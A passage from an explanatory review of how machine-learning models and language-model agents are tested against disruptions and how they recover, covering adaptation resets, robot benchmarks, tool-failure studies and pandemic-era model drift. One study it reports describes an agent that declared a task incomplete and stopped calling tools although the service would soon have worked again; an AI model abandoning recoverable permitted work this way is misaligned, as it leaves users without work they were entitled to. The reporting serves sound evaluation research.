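On a harder stream, in which each corruption gradually gave way to the next, the ETA method scored only 0.3 per cent, below the unadapted model's 1.3 per cent. Full resets raised this to 9.8 per cent and selective resets to 17.1 per cent. Lim and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, using ROID as the base. Replacing the warning sign with a fixed schedule lowered the score by 2.5 points on average, and resetting every layer lowered it by 2.9. Both the timing and the extent of a reset therefore seem to matter.

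Resetting a model on a fixed schedule can also look more effective than it is if conditions change at regular intervals. On one version of the hard stream, full resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6 to 14.0 per cent. When Lim and colleagues chose the duration of each corruption at random, full resets lowered accuracy slightly, from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent. Selective resets helped in both cases. A tester can check for this effect by varying the length of the disrupted phase.

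False alarms were sometimes useful. When Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold, the model reset more often when it was not close to collapse, and its performance improved. In the earlier example of a running average with correct labels, a needless reset always made the estimate worse. Resets probably helped here because they restore a fully trained model and discard changes that came partly from the model's own mistakes.

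*SloMo-Fast* views resets less favourably, arguing that they erase knowledge the model will need when a condition returns. Its method uses a student model and two teachers. One teacher follows the student quickly, while the other changes slowly and learns from typical features of each class, collected from confident and stable predictions. The final prediction combines the student with the slow teacher.

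The researchers grouped the 15 corruptions into noise, blur, weather, digital effects and distortion, and repeated the groups in cycles. On CIFAR-100-C, selective resets had an error rate of 40.5 per cent, compared with 31.4 per cent for ReservoirTTA and 26.9 per cent for SloMo-Fast. Selective resets also had the highest error of the six methods compared on the other two sets of photographs.

These results conflict with those of Lim and colleagues, who found that selective resets did better than ReservoirTTA on recurring conditions. Each group got the best results with its own method, and the two used different streams, so the conflict may come from the choice of corruptions or from how carefully each group tuned the competing methods. But the seven-point gain over 20 visits shows that a model with selective resets can build on earlier visits.

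Some of the *SloMo-Fast* figures are also odd. The method's error on CIFAR-10-C, a similar set with ten classes, is 12.4 per cent in one comparison and at least 14.6 per cent in another. Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C was 62.2 per cent when the corruptions appeared once in sequence, but 34.7 per cent on the cyclic stream, where its errors should have had more time to accumulate. The two tests must differ in something besides the repetition.

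*SloMo-Fast* also defines a forgetting ratio, which would be useful for online learners such as CORAL. For each earlier condition, the tester subtracts the model's present accuracy from its best accuracy so far, then averages the differences. If accuracy on blurred pictures has fallen from 80 per cent to 74 and accuracy on noisy ones from 75 to 65, the ratio is (6 + 10)/2 = 8 points. The tester measures accuracy on reserved pictures, so the result doesn't depend on how quickly the model relearns when a condition returns.

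### Remedies and their costs

The table uses the single estimate to roughly compare the main remedies, assuming 30 dark red cubes and r = 0.1. The last column gives the number of new lit red cubes needed to bring the gap below 5 per cent.

| Remedy | Gap after 30 dark cubes | Gap when the light returns | Lit cubes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: keep learning | 4% | 96% | 29 |
| Freeze the estimate | 100% | 0% | 0 |
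| Reset to a saved copy when the light returns | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| After each cube, move 5% of the way back to the saved copy | 35% | 65% | 17 |
| Keep separate estimates for light and dark | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Replay one stored lit cube after each new cube | 53% | 47% | 11 |

The table assumes that the system knows immediately when the light has returned, which makes a reset to a saved copy look ideal. For CORAL, a sensor on the lamps would be enough, and a copy of such a small classifier would take up almost no memory. Without a sensor, the system has to detect the change from the data. After 20 lit red cubes, the estimate has closed 88 per cent of the gap without a reset, so a reset triggered by a slow detector would help very little. A reset while the lamps are still off would throw away useful learning.

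Blending needs no detector, because it constantly pulls the model towards the saved copy. However, this pull also stops the model from adapting fully. In this example, the estimate could close at most about 66 per cent of the gap in the dark, however long the darkness lasted. Some methods of this kind also need a lot of computation. In *SloMo-Fast*'s comparison, CoTTA took 1.85 seconds per batch on average, ROID 0.30, SloMo-Fast 0.24 and Tent 0.01.

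Separate models help most when a disruption recurs, because the model for the dark has already learned its task. Rimawi proposes using separate models in future work on systems like CORAL. A supervising model would label current conditions as familiar, new or anomalous and switch to the appropriate classifier. Each classifier would keep its own learning rate, so training in the dark would not slow later learning in the light.

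However, the system has to store a model for every condition. Each model also learns from only part of the data, which may be why ReservoirTTA started almost four points below plain ROID in the 20-visit test and was still behind at the end. It did better when the corruptions changed gradually. Combined with a base method called EATA, it was about one point more accurate than selective resets on the easy and medium streams, but selective resets were far better on the hard one.

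Replay means storing old examples and mixing them into later training. It looks poor in the table because a single number can only be a compromise between light and dark. A classifier could instead learn that two different histograms both mean "red". CORAL could easily replay its lit pictures, but replay needs storage and extra training, and *SloMo-Fast* points out that privacy rules often prevent a deployed system from keeping its original data. *SloMo-Fast* instead stores features from recent inputs, though storing more of them did not always help. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, its error was 53 per cent with 20 stored features per class and 64 per cent with 100, perhaps because the larger store included less reliable features.

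Replay also can't help if a red cube in the dark and a green cube in the light produce the same histogram, because the classifier would then receive contradictory labels for identical inputs. CORAL would need another input to tell them apart, such as the brightness of the empty belt.

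## How does the test work for systems that act on their surroundings?

When a disruption ends, a frozen model returns to its old performance if its inputs return to normal, but they may not if the system acts on its surroundings. For example, fog on the lens might make a delivery robot take a wrong turn. When the lens clears, the camera works again but shows the wrong street.

For the same reason, a tester can't replay a recorded stream to such a system. CORAL's stored pictures work because the box that one cube goes into doesn't affect the picture of the next. A recording from the delivery robot contains only the views along its original route. If a simulated disruption makes the robot turn left instead of right, the next recorded picture shows a street the robot isn't on. The tester therefore has to introduce the disruption while the robot interacts with real or simulated surroundings.

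A recording can still supply part of the test. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a workbench for language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools. The workbench records every tool's response in a first run, then repeats the run with a response altered. During the repeat, it answers matching calls from the recording and switches to the live tools once the agent departs from its original course.

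Control runs are also harder to pair. Two runs can start identically, but once the system acts differently in one of them, item 500 of one no longer corresponds to item 500 of the other, so the tester has to compare averages over many runs.

### Disruptions in Robust-Gymnasium

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its surroundings, acts, and uses the resulting rewards to improve its rule for choosing actions, called a policy. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 60 tasks, mostly with simulated robots, in which a tester can disrupt any part of this loop.

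| Part disrupted | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a running robot's sensor readings |
| Action | Add the same kind of noise to the motor commands after the policy has chosen them |
| Reward | Add noise to the score from which the agent learns |
| Environment | Raise gravity by half, or lengthen the robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5 |

An environment disruptor alters the simulated world, unlike CORAL's darkness filter, which altered only data. Reward noise matters mainly while the agent is learning, because a trained policy normally doesn't use the reward. Noise in the observations can have lasting physical effects. For example, a robot with a wrong estimate of how far it is leaning may place its foot badly and start to fall.

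The tester can apply a disruptor during both training and testing, or during testing alone. The disruptor can act at every step, at fixed intervals or at random moments. Gu and colleagues tried intervals of 50, 100 and 500 steps on a four-legged robot. The table shows their main results for each type of algorithm.

| Algorithms | Disruption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (standard) | Noise of 0.1 or 0.15 in a running robot's observations or actions | Reward fell quickly as noise increased, especially after noise-free training |
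| OMPO (designed for robustness) | Changing gravity and wind, or changing torso and foot length | Much lower reward than in stable conditions |
| RSC, ATLA, DBC (designed for robustness) | Doors and objects whose properties vary together | RSC was the most stable, but it has to generate extra training data |
| CRPO, PCRPO (designed for safety) | Noise of 0.15 or 0.3 in a walking robot's actions or safety signal | CRPO declined quickly; PCRPO did better with noise than without |
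| MAPPO, IPPO (several agents) | Noise in observations, actions or rewards | Both declined |

Gu and colleagues discuss the direction of these effects but not their size in percentages. The noise levels alone don't show how severe the disruption is, because an error of 0.1 is large for a reading that normally varies by 0.2 and negligible for one that varies by 10.

At the same noise level, disturbing PPO's observations every 50 steps lowered its reward more than disturbing them every 100 steps. But the shorter interval also doubles the total number of disturbances, from 10 to 20 over 1,000 steps. A tester could separate the effect of frequency from the effect of the total number by comparing 20 scattered disturbances with 20 in a row.

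In another test, a language model received the robot's state and reward and generated false observations for the policy. These reduced PPO's performance more than random noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did. The comparison may be uneven, because the published example code instructs the language model to stay within a set range but doesn't check that its output does.

None of these tests has a steady phase followed by a disrupted phase and then a recovery phase. In the closest experiment, PPO learned from noisy rewards and then ran without noise. Gu and colleagues suggest that such training may improve performance in ordinary conditions. The experiment examines the after-effects of noisy training, not whether a robot that stumbles can regain its balance. In the tests that apply disturbances at intervals, ordinary steps follow each disturbance, but the total reward combines them with the disturbed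 steps.

A tester could build the missing sequence with the same software by switching a disruptor on and off within an episode, which is one attempt at the task. The disruption needs to end before the episode does, because the simulator usually returns the robot to a starting position before the next one. That reset would undo any physical damage, as if someone had carried the delivery robot back to its route.

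### A workstation that loses capacity

The effects of a disruption in a factory also outlast the disruption itself. Suppose eight jobs an hour arrive at a workstation that can process ten. If a fault cuts its capacity to four an hour for three hours, 12 jobs pile up. After the repair, the workstation clears the backlog at two jobs an hour, so waiting times take another six hours to return to normal. Throughput, the number of jobs finished per hour, is misleading during this period because it rises to ten, above its usual eight, while jobs are still late.

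In *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026) compared three ways of deciding which machine should do which job next. They tracked rolling throughput and recorded when the last job finished in a simulated factory where an important workstation suddenly lost capacity at time 12.

The paper's own system, RACE-Sched, always uses a simple priority rule to make decisions, each in less than a tenth of a millisecond. In the background, at regular intervals or when performance drops, a language model writes new rules and tests them in a separate simulation. A new rule replaces the current one only if it does clearly better. One update takes between 77 and 114 seconds on average, depending on the language model and the set of problems.

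HMPSAC is a reinforcement-learning scheduler. "Single Cold" uses a fixed rule and appears to be RACE-Sched without its library of earlier rules or its repeated improvements.

RACE-Sched finished at 29.6 and Single Cold, the slowest, at 35.0. RACE-Sched's total time was 15 per cent less than Single Cold's. Adapting to the failure could shorten only the time after it, and that time was 23 per cent less for RACE-Sched. HMPSAC's throughput was erratic and took a long time to recover.

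The failure may not explain all of this gap, because RACE-Sched might also have finished first in an undisturbed factory. A control run without the failure would settle this. On average across the same set of problems, the version without the library and the repeated improvements produced schedules about 5 per cent longer than the full system's. In the failure test, Single Cold's schedule was 18 per cent longer, so adaptation probably helped, although this is a single scenario.

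The speed of the recovery is harder to judge. To make their benchmarks reproducible, Cao and colleagues ran the scheduler and the language model one at a time. If they did so here too, the simulated factory may have paused while the language model wrote the new rule. A real factory would have kept using the old rule for a minute or two.

RACE-Sched restored throughput to its earlier level, but Cao and colleagues don't report a repair of the workstation. The experiment therefore has only a steady phase and a disrupted phase. It shows that RACE-Sched adapted to losing the workstation, but it doesn't test whether a rule written for the damaged factory would still work well after a repair.

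### Tool failures in language-model agents

For a language-model agent, the surroundings are its tools, such as a booking service or a file system. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks. In each disrupted run, a single fault occurred, and later calls worked normally. The table shows how often a run ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, and how often the agent treated the tool's response as a problem.

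| Fault | Same end state | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 60.4% | 58.8% |

The first row is the control. Even two fault-free runs often ended differently, because the models choose their words partly at random. Timeouts made little difference, but without the control a tester might conclude that they ruin 40 per cent of tasks. Only the missing tool clearly had an effect. Kraishan explains that no retry can restore a lost tool, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that later calls behaved normally.

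Wrong values did much more damage in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The study compared explicit errors with silent ones, in which a tool returns a false but well-formed answer. The fault affected either the first call only or every call to the tool. The table shows task success for two of the nine models, with and without a prompt that warned of tool failures and explained how to recover.

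| Task success (per cent) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.0 | – | 71.3 | – |
| Explicit error, first call only | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Explicit error, every call | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Silent error, first call only | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Silent error, every call | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

It hardly mattered whether a silent error was temporary, because the agent received no warning. A second call would have returned the right answer, but an agent that accepts the first answer has no reason to make one, so an error that lasts for one call affects the rest of the task.

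The two studies probably disagree about silent errors because they score different things. Kraishan compares the final state of the files, bookings and other records. If an agent only reads a false value and repeats it to the user, those records can still be correct. In the tasks Zhu and colleagues built, later steps tend to use the false value.

Warnings also had different effects in the two studies. Kraishan added a line telling two of the models to check each result, but detection didn't improve. The other study's longer prompt, which explained what to do about a failure, helped both models in the table under every type of fault.

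In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of faults, including 30-second delays, calls that never return and corrupted responses. They set the mix of faults from problem reports in 1,774 public software projects. Average task scores fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, a loss of 60 per cent. In 12 per cent of the runs meant to include faults, none occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding these runs increases the loss to 67 per cent. A tester therefore needs to record how many faults each run received, since a system that acts can avoid part of the disruption.

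None of these three studies reports success separately for the periods before, during and after a fault. Iannillo and colleagues could hardly have measured the last period, because 91 per cent of the faults in their mix were permanent. Kraishan's runs continue under normal conditions after the fault, but the score covers the whole task. To measure recovery, a tester could give the agent a second, ordinary task in the same session once the tool works again. Any loss on the second task compared with an undisturbed session would be an after-effect of the fault.

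### Recovery of the model, the task and the software

After a tool failure, the model, the task and the surrounding software may each need to recover. The model has recovered when it makes good decisions again, the task when the work reaches the right result, and the software when its services are running and its records match what happened.

A task can still fail after the software recovers. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file reports in a real installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. Some runs included a rate limit, a refusal to accept requests that lasted one or five seconds. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a neutral reminder or advice listing the unfinished steps. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, completed 142 of 216 tasks with the reminder and 124 with the advice.

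In 20 matched pairs of runs, all involving a rate limit, the agent succeeded with the reminder and failed with the advice. After the advice, it reported that the task was incomplete and called no more tools, although GitLab would soon have accepted its requests. This may be because the advice included an instruction to report any step that remained blocked, but Gupta could not isolate that instruction's effect. In later tests with a revised recovery policy, the newer models Sol and Claude completed every recoverable case observed, with or without advice.

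An agent can also recover from a corrupted output. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines faults that corrupt the model's own output. The agents tested recovered from between 3.3 and 25.9 per cent of malformed tool calls, for example by confirming that the intended change had not happened and sending a corrected call. A test that stopped at the corrupted output would have counted these recoveries as failures.

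*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tests the software alone by using the same 96 recorded model responses throughout. Suppose the software crashes after an agent sends an update to a customer's ticket but before the software records the result. Sending the request again may update the ticket twice, but if the first request never arrived, not resending it loses the update.

Xu's full system logs each action before sending it, labels it so that the receiving system can ignore repeats, and checks the receiving system after a crash. It recovered in all 300 trials, compared with 200 of 300 for a version without the log and related safeguards. Neither version duplicated an action. A third version, with the log but without the check, also produced no duplicates, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. Xu therefore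 treats preventing duplicates and recovering as separate properties. The full system had about a seventh of the throughput of the simplest version.

A new disruption can arrive while the software is still dealing with the last one. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes software that runs fixed checks on every change an AI system proposes before accepting it. Suppose a delayed flight disrupts a family's travel plan, and a road closes while the software is preparing a new plan. The software discards the new plan because it accounts only for the delay, adds the closure to a list of unresolved disruptions and starts again from the last accepted plan.

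Chang and Geng injected further failures at four points in the repair, with one, two or three levels of interruption, for a total of 12 scenarios. In all 12, the software rejected the outdated repair, kept every disruption on its list and accepted no invalid change. It needed at most three rounds of repair, against a theoretical limit of nine. These were deterministic tests of the logic, without heavy load or failing computers. They also tested the software's recovery more than the task's, since a plan that passes every check can still make the family late for dinner.

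In a separate scheduling test, Chang and Geng simulated a machine breakdown in six workshops. Repairing only the affected part of the schedule changed about 7 operations on average, while rescheduling all the unfinished work changed about 60. The full reschedule finished the work sooner, but every change may require someone to move parts or reset a machine. A tester who compares only completion times could therefore choose the more disruptive repair.

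## Do simulated disruptions predict what happens in deployment?

Simulated disruptions give a rough guide to which models will cope best with real ones. There is much less evidence that they predict how far performance will fall, and hardly any that they predict how quickly it will recover.

### From a test result to a prediction

Suppose CORAL recovers after 115 dark pictures in a test, which takes about 52 minutes at its usual pace. The plant manager can expect the same recovery time when the lamps really fail only if the failure affects the classifier, the rest of the robot and the person at the belt in the way the simulator assumes.

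The tester may have chosen the wrong disruption. A test measures the damage from one event, but the damage over a year also depends on how often the event happens. If a lamp failure causes 118 extra mistakes and happens twice a year, it adds 236 mistakes a year. If a new batch of paint causes only 40 but arrives every month, it adds 480, and a tester who simulated only lamp failures would have studied the smaller problem. Even if the tester chose the right disruption, the real one can be more severe or last longer than the simulated one.

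Real events also tend to cause several faults at once. A power cut could switch off the lamps, restart the camera with its default settings and stop the belt so that cubes pile up. A darkness filter imitates only the loss of light.

The simulator can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Labels may arrive later in deployment than in the test, which delays any recovery that depends on them. People are also harder to simulate than lamps. Someone who has to label every second cube may get careless or ignore the prompts, which would slow the recovery. But they may also fetch a spare lamp or stop the belt, which would end the disruption sooner than in the test.

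Ranking models requires weaker assumptions than predicting their recovery times. If every model recovers 20 items sooner in the simulator than in deployment, the ranking is still correct. The ranking is wrong only when the simulator leaves out something that affects some models more than others. This may have happened with CORAL's weighted score, which shortened disruptions in Rimawi's simulations but never led to recovery on the physical robot.

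### Artificial and natural shifts

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same models on both artificial and real disturbances. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models were trained on the same collection of ordinary street photographs. The researchers scored them on photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

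| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The average score over all 15 corruptions accounts for 58 per cent of the variation between models in real conditions (the square of the correlation), which makes it useful for choosing among them. Artificial fog accounts for only 12 per cent of the variation between models in real fog, and artificial frost is a much better guide. Looking realistic doesn't seem to matter much, since the artificial snow looks quite different from real snow but still has the highest correlation.

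The figure for night is weaker evidence against CORAL's darkness filter than it seems, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter and so imitates night poorly.

Agnihotri and colleagues go too far, even apart from the result for fog, when they conclude that researchers don't need to photograph real bad conditions. A correlation shows that two tests rank models similarly, but not that performance falls by the same amount in both. If three models score 70, 60 and 50 in artificial fog and 40, 30 and 20 in real fog, the correlation is 1, yet the artificial test overestimates each model's real score by 30 points. Some of the agreement may also reflect general quality, because a model that is better at recognising cars will tend to do better in both tests. The study also used only one collection of real photographs and one level of severity.

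Rankings can also change between artificial and natural shifts. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares ways of training image classifiers, including one in which a model learns to copy another model's attention patterns (which parts of a picture it relates to each other). The methods ranked differently on artificial corruptions than on natural shifts. On the corruptions, a fine-tuned model scored 75.5 per cent, one trained from scratch scored 72.2, and three that had learned by copying scored between 70.7 and 71.2. The first two figures come from single runs, so this is weak evidence. One of the copying models gained 6.1 points just by finishing its training, more than the gap between it and the fine-tuned model. A tester who compares models at different stages of training could mistake such a gain for robustness.

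Testers can reasonably use a varied set of artificial corruptions to narrow down a list of models, but they need at least some real examples to test for a specific hazard such as fog.

### Models during COVID-19

The pandemic disrupted many models at once, including those that forecast electricity demand. Électricité de France (EDF), the main French supplier, forecasts demand with models that add up the separate effects of temperature, time of year, recent demand and other factors. Their average error is normally around 1 per cent, but it was around 5 per cent in the first weeks of the 2020 lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

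*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) replays this period with several versions of the model, all trained on data up to August 2019.

| Average error (per cent) | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Continual updating | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
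| Continual updating, with the date of the break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Correction learned from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |

Errors rose because businesses closed and people stayed at home. Demand fell, weekdays began to resemble Saturdays, and the unadapted model kept predicting too much. It improved in the second period without retraining, probably because demand partly returned to normal and because the model's inputs include demand on the previous day and in the previous week.

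The updating versions rescale the separate effects after each new observation. For the version in the third row, the researchers also sharply increased the model's uncertainty about its old scaling on the date the lockdown began. The model could then make one large adjustment without becoming oversensitive for the rest of the year. A deployed model would have this advantage only if someone recognised the break immediately.

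The last two rows are the most interesting for a tester because both show attempts to anticipate a disruption. Italy locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues measured how the Italian model had to change and applied the same changes to the French one. On the first two days, this reduced the error by about a third compared with the unadapted model. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and in the second period the correction nearly doubled the error, even though it was based on a real lockdown.

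Treating every day as a Saturday is a simple way to simulate a lockdown. By itself, it was worse than making no adjustment, but it helped when combined with other forecasts because it predicted too little demand when they predicted too much. Adding it to a weighted mixture reduced the first month's error from 3.01 to 2.54 per cent.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days, and treats the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the original formula to recalculate scores for more than five million veterans a year. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of high-risk patients who did either fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent, and the algorithm wrongly flagged an estimated 18,288 more people. Almost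 all of this change happened after 2018.

Kolla and colleagues found large changes in 19 inputs, many of them related to hospital visits, telehealth and laboratory tests. However, retraining the algorithm without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the drift. They also point to a fall in the share of veterans who died or went into hospital, from 3.76 to 2.97 per cent, and their figures allow a rough check of how much this explains. In 2016, the algorithm flagged 48.4 per cent of the patients who went on to have one of these outcomes. If it had flagged the same share in 2020, the successful flags would have been

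0.484 × 2.97 = 1.44 per cent of all veterans.

Since the algorithm always flags about 10 per cent of veterans, 14.4 per cent of its flags would have been correct, and the actual share was almost exactly that. The algorithm ranked patients about as well as before, which is also why its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it) remained stable.

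A tester could have anticipated this by removing about 22 per cent of the patients with the outcome from the 2016 data. Adding noise to the laboratory values would have simulated the wrong problem. It is unclear from the numbers how many of the extra flags were medically mistaken, because some seriously ill people may have avoided hospital during the pandemic.

It is less clear whether updating helps in hospitals. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model learned from records up to 2018 and then processed those from 2019 and 2020 in order. Updating it whenever a detector found a shift worked better during the pandemic than leaving it unchanged. The reported gain in AUC, 0.44, is hard to believe, though the direction of the result is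 more credible. The maximum AUC is 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Subasri and colleagues chose their detector by testing it on random noise and swapped columns. On real records, the detector found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. It also found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, but none when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. A tester might well have expected the new heart test to be more disruptive than the change in ordering.

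### Did performance return afterwards?

A frozen model regains its old performance if the old conditions return, but after the pandemic they sometimes didn't. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* describes a random forest trained on pre-COVID-19 data to predict patient numbers. Without retraining, its errors were considerably larger after the pandemic than before, whereas a disruption-stream test would have predicted a full recovery.

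Other models did recover. *Unraveling the drivers of leptospirosis risk in Thailand using machine learning* reports that the AUC of a model for predicting leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, was lowest in 2021 and returned to 0.951 in 2022. The study suggests that travel restrictions and changes in when people sought care caused the fall. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 2022 was 0.861 to 0.999, so the recovery may have been less complete than it looks. This was a research model, and nothing indicates that anyone had deployed it.

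Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026) may also have found an after-effect in electricity forecasting. In *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, they trained models on data from February 2020 to March 2022, including counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, and tested them on data from August 2022 to February 2023. Removing the COVID-19 inputs reduced the best model's error by 1.7 per cent, and they concluded that the model was still applying pandemic patterns after people had stopped behaving that way. This resembles the second drop in a disruption-stream test, but the reduction in error is only about 140 megawatt-hours a day in a region that uses around 325,000, and with 165 test days it could be due to chance.

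Recordings of such events can also serve as test streams. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) compares forecasting methods on data from the period after a COVID-19 lockdown and from the French energy crisis of winter 2022–23. The disruptions in these recordings are real, including their connected faults and uneven recovery. But few such recordings exist, and researchers who keep reusing them may end up with models that suit past crises better than future ones.

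### What practitioners do before release

Some practitioners simulate shifts before they release a model, but the evidence comes from a small group. For *"It Comes in Notebooks"* (2026), Shome, Cruz and colleagues interviewed 13 people in Europe with experience deploying machine-learning models. The researchers found participants through their own networks and social media. Participants had a median of four years' experience, and about 30 per cent worked in universities. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes each and ran from December 2024 to March 2025. The first author coded the transcripts, and the team grouped the codes into themes.

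Two participants described testing models on data with week-by-week shifts that imitated the drift they had seen in production. One started with popular regions, then extended the test to a whole country and eventually a continent. A third looked for difficult cases by filtering insurance claims by policy, amount and disease. None of the three described a return to ordinary data. But the interviews were about turning prototypes into working products, so they don't show how common recovery tests are.

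Participants who generated artificial data to check their software doubted that it could really test a model, because it doesn't reproduce the scale and variety of production data. Shome and colleagues report that participants consistently thought nothing replaces validation in production. One participant did this with A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a model and compare the results. An A/B test takes place under real conditions, but it normally covers only those that occur while it runs, so it can't show how a model handles darkness if the lamps don't fail during the test.

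One participant recalled a failure that few testers would think to simulate. Someone changed a database query, and the development team had chosen not to tell the operations team about its decisions, to save time on coordination. The software kept running with wrong data, and the participant estimated the potential damage at close to millions of euros. The company then added automatic alerts.

### Rebuilding a shift seen in production

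A tester can wait for a disruption to appear and then reproduce it, rather than guess in advance which one will come. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this before the correct answers for current data are available. The method estimates how well the model is performing now and how much a given repair would help.

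Engineers often monitor changes in the inputs while they wait for labels, but a large change in the inputs may barely affect the model's performance. Conversely, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that monitoring performance alone is a poor way to detect changes in X-ray data.

The running example is a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Suppose recorded listening falls. Customers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or the software may have failed to match listening records to customers and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before. The inputs look similar in both cases, but the correct predictions differ. Leest and colleagues call the first a population change and the second a materialisation change, meaning a change in how software turns events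 into the model's inputs.

They simulated each change and estimated the model's F1 with two existing methods. Reweighting gives more weight to old, labelled customer records that resemble current ones. Optimal transport pairs current records with old ones and gives them the old labels. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true F1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
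|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works for one cause and does worse than assuming no change for the other. When both causes were present, neither worked.

The new method handles the two separately, in five steps:

1. Record how the software produces each input, such as whether records matched or how old a stored total was.
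2. Compare these records with those from an earlier period that has labels, and identify what changed.
3. Apply the same faults to the earlier data. If 60 per cent of ages are now missing, delete ages until the same share is missing there, and fill the gaps as the live software does.
4. Reweight the earlier customers so that they match the current ones on inputs the faults did not affect.
5. Run the model on the result and score it with the known labels.

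To estimate the value of a repair, the tester repeats the last step with one fault removed. Suppose half of the earlier customers were new, but 80 per cent of current customers are. New customers then get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and established ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the faulty model is right about 70 per cent of new customers and 90 per cent of established ones, its estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 74 per cent. A repair that raised the two figures to 85 and 92 per cent would raise the estimated accuracy to 86.4 per cent, a gain of 12.4 points. Without the reweighting, the estimated gain would be 8.5 points.

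Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets that contain differences between populations, and on data about cancelled subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. They added six types of fault: missing fields, failed matches, out-of-date totals, delayed events, changed categories and partial software updates. With missing data, the method's average error in estimating F1 was 2.6 points on the 12 datasets, compared with 4.0 for reweighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. For subscriptions, the errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2 points. For loans with missing data, however, assuming no change gave a smaller F1 error than the method, 2.9 points compared with 3.4.

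Accounting for the current population improved estimates of a repair's value in every combination of dataset, fault type and measure. The estimates also improved as engineers identified more faults, so the method doesn't need a complete list to be useful.

A 12-week example with the subscription data shows how this might help an engineer. Labels arrived 37 days late, and the researchers introduced five faults. In week 6, many customer profiles failed to match, but fixing this would hardly have helped. A less noticeable error in payment categories mattered more. In week 9, correcting the currency units was the most valuable repair, but a test that ignored the change in population estimated that it would do slight harm.

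The method missed the sharpest fall, in week 8. That fall was already in the data, not caused by the faults the researchers introduced, and it coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate, for reasons nobody established. The method could reproduce known, introduced faults but not this natural change. It also assumes that customers who look the same on the unaffected inputs still behave the same, which may not hold in a crisis.

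Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults in the experiments and have not tried the method on a live system. They also didn't test models that keep learning. A tester could extend the method to such models by using the rebuilt data as the disrupted phase of a stream.

### What official texts ask for

The two best-known official texts call for the properties that a disruption-stream test measures, but neither prescribes the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and states that systems should degrade safely when they can't keep working normally. It recommends that organisations evaluate and document resilience and monitor systems in production, but sets no pass mark.

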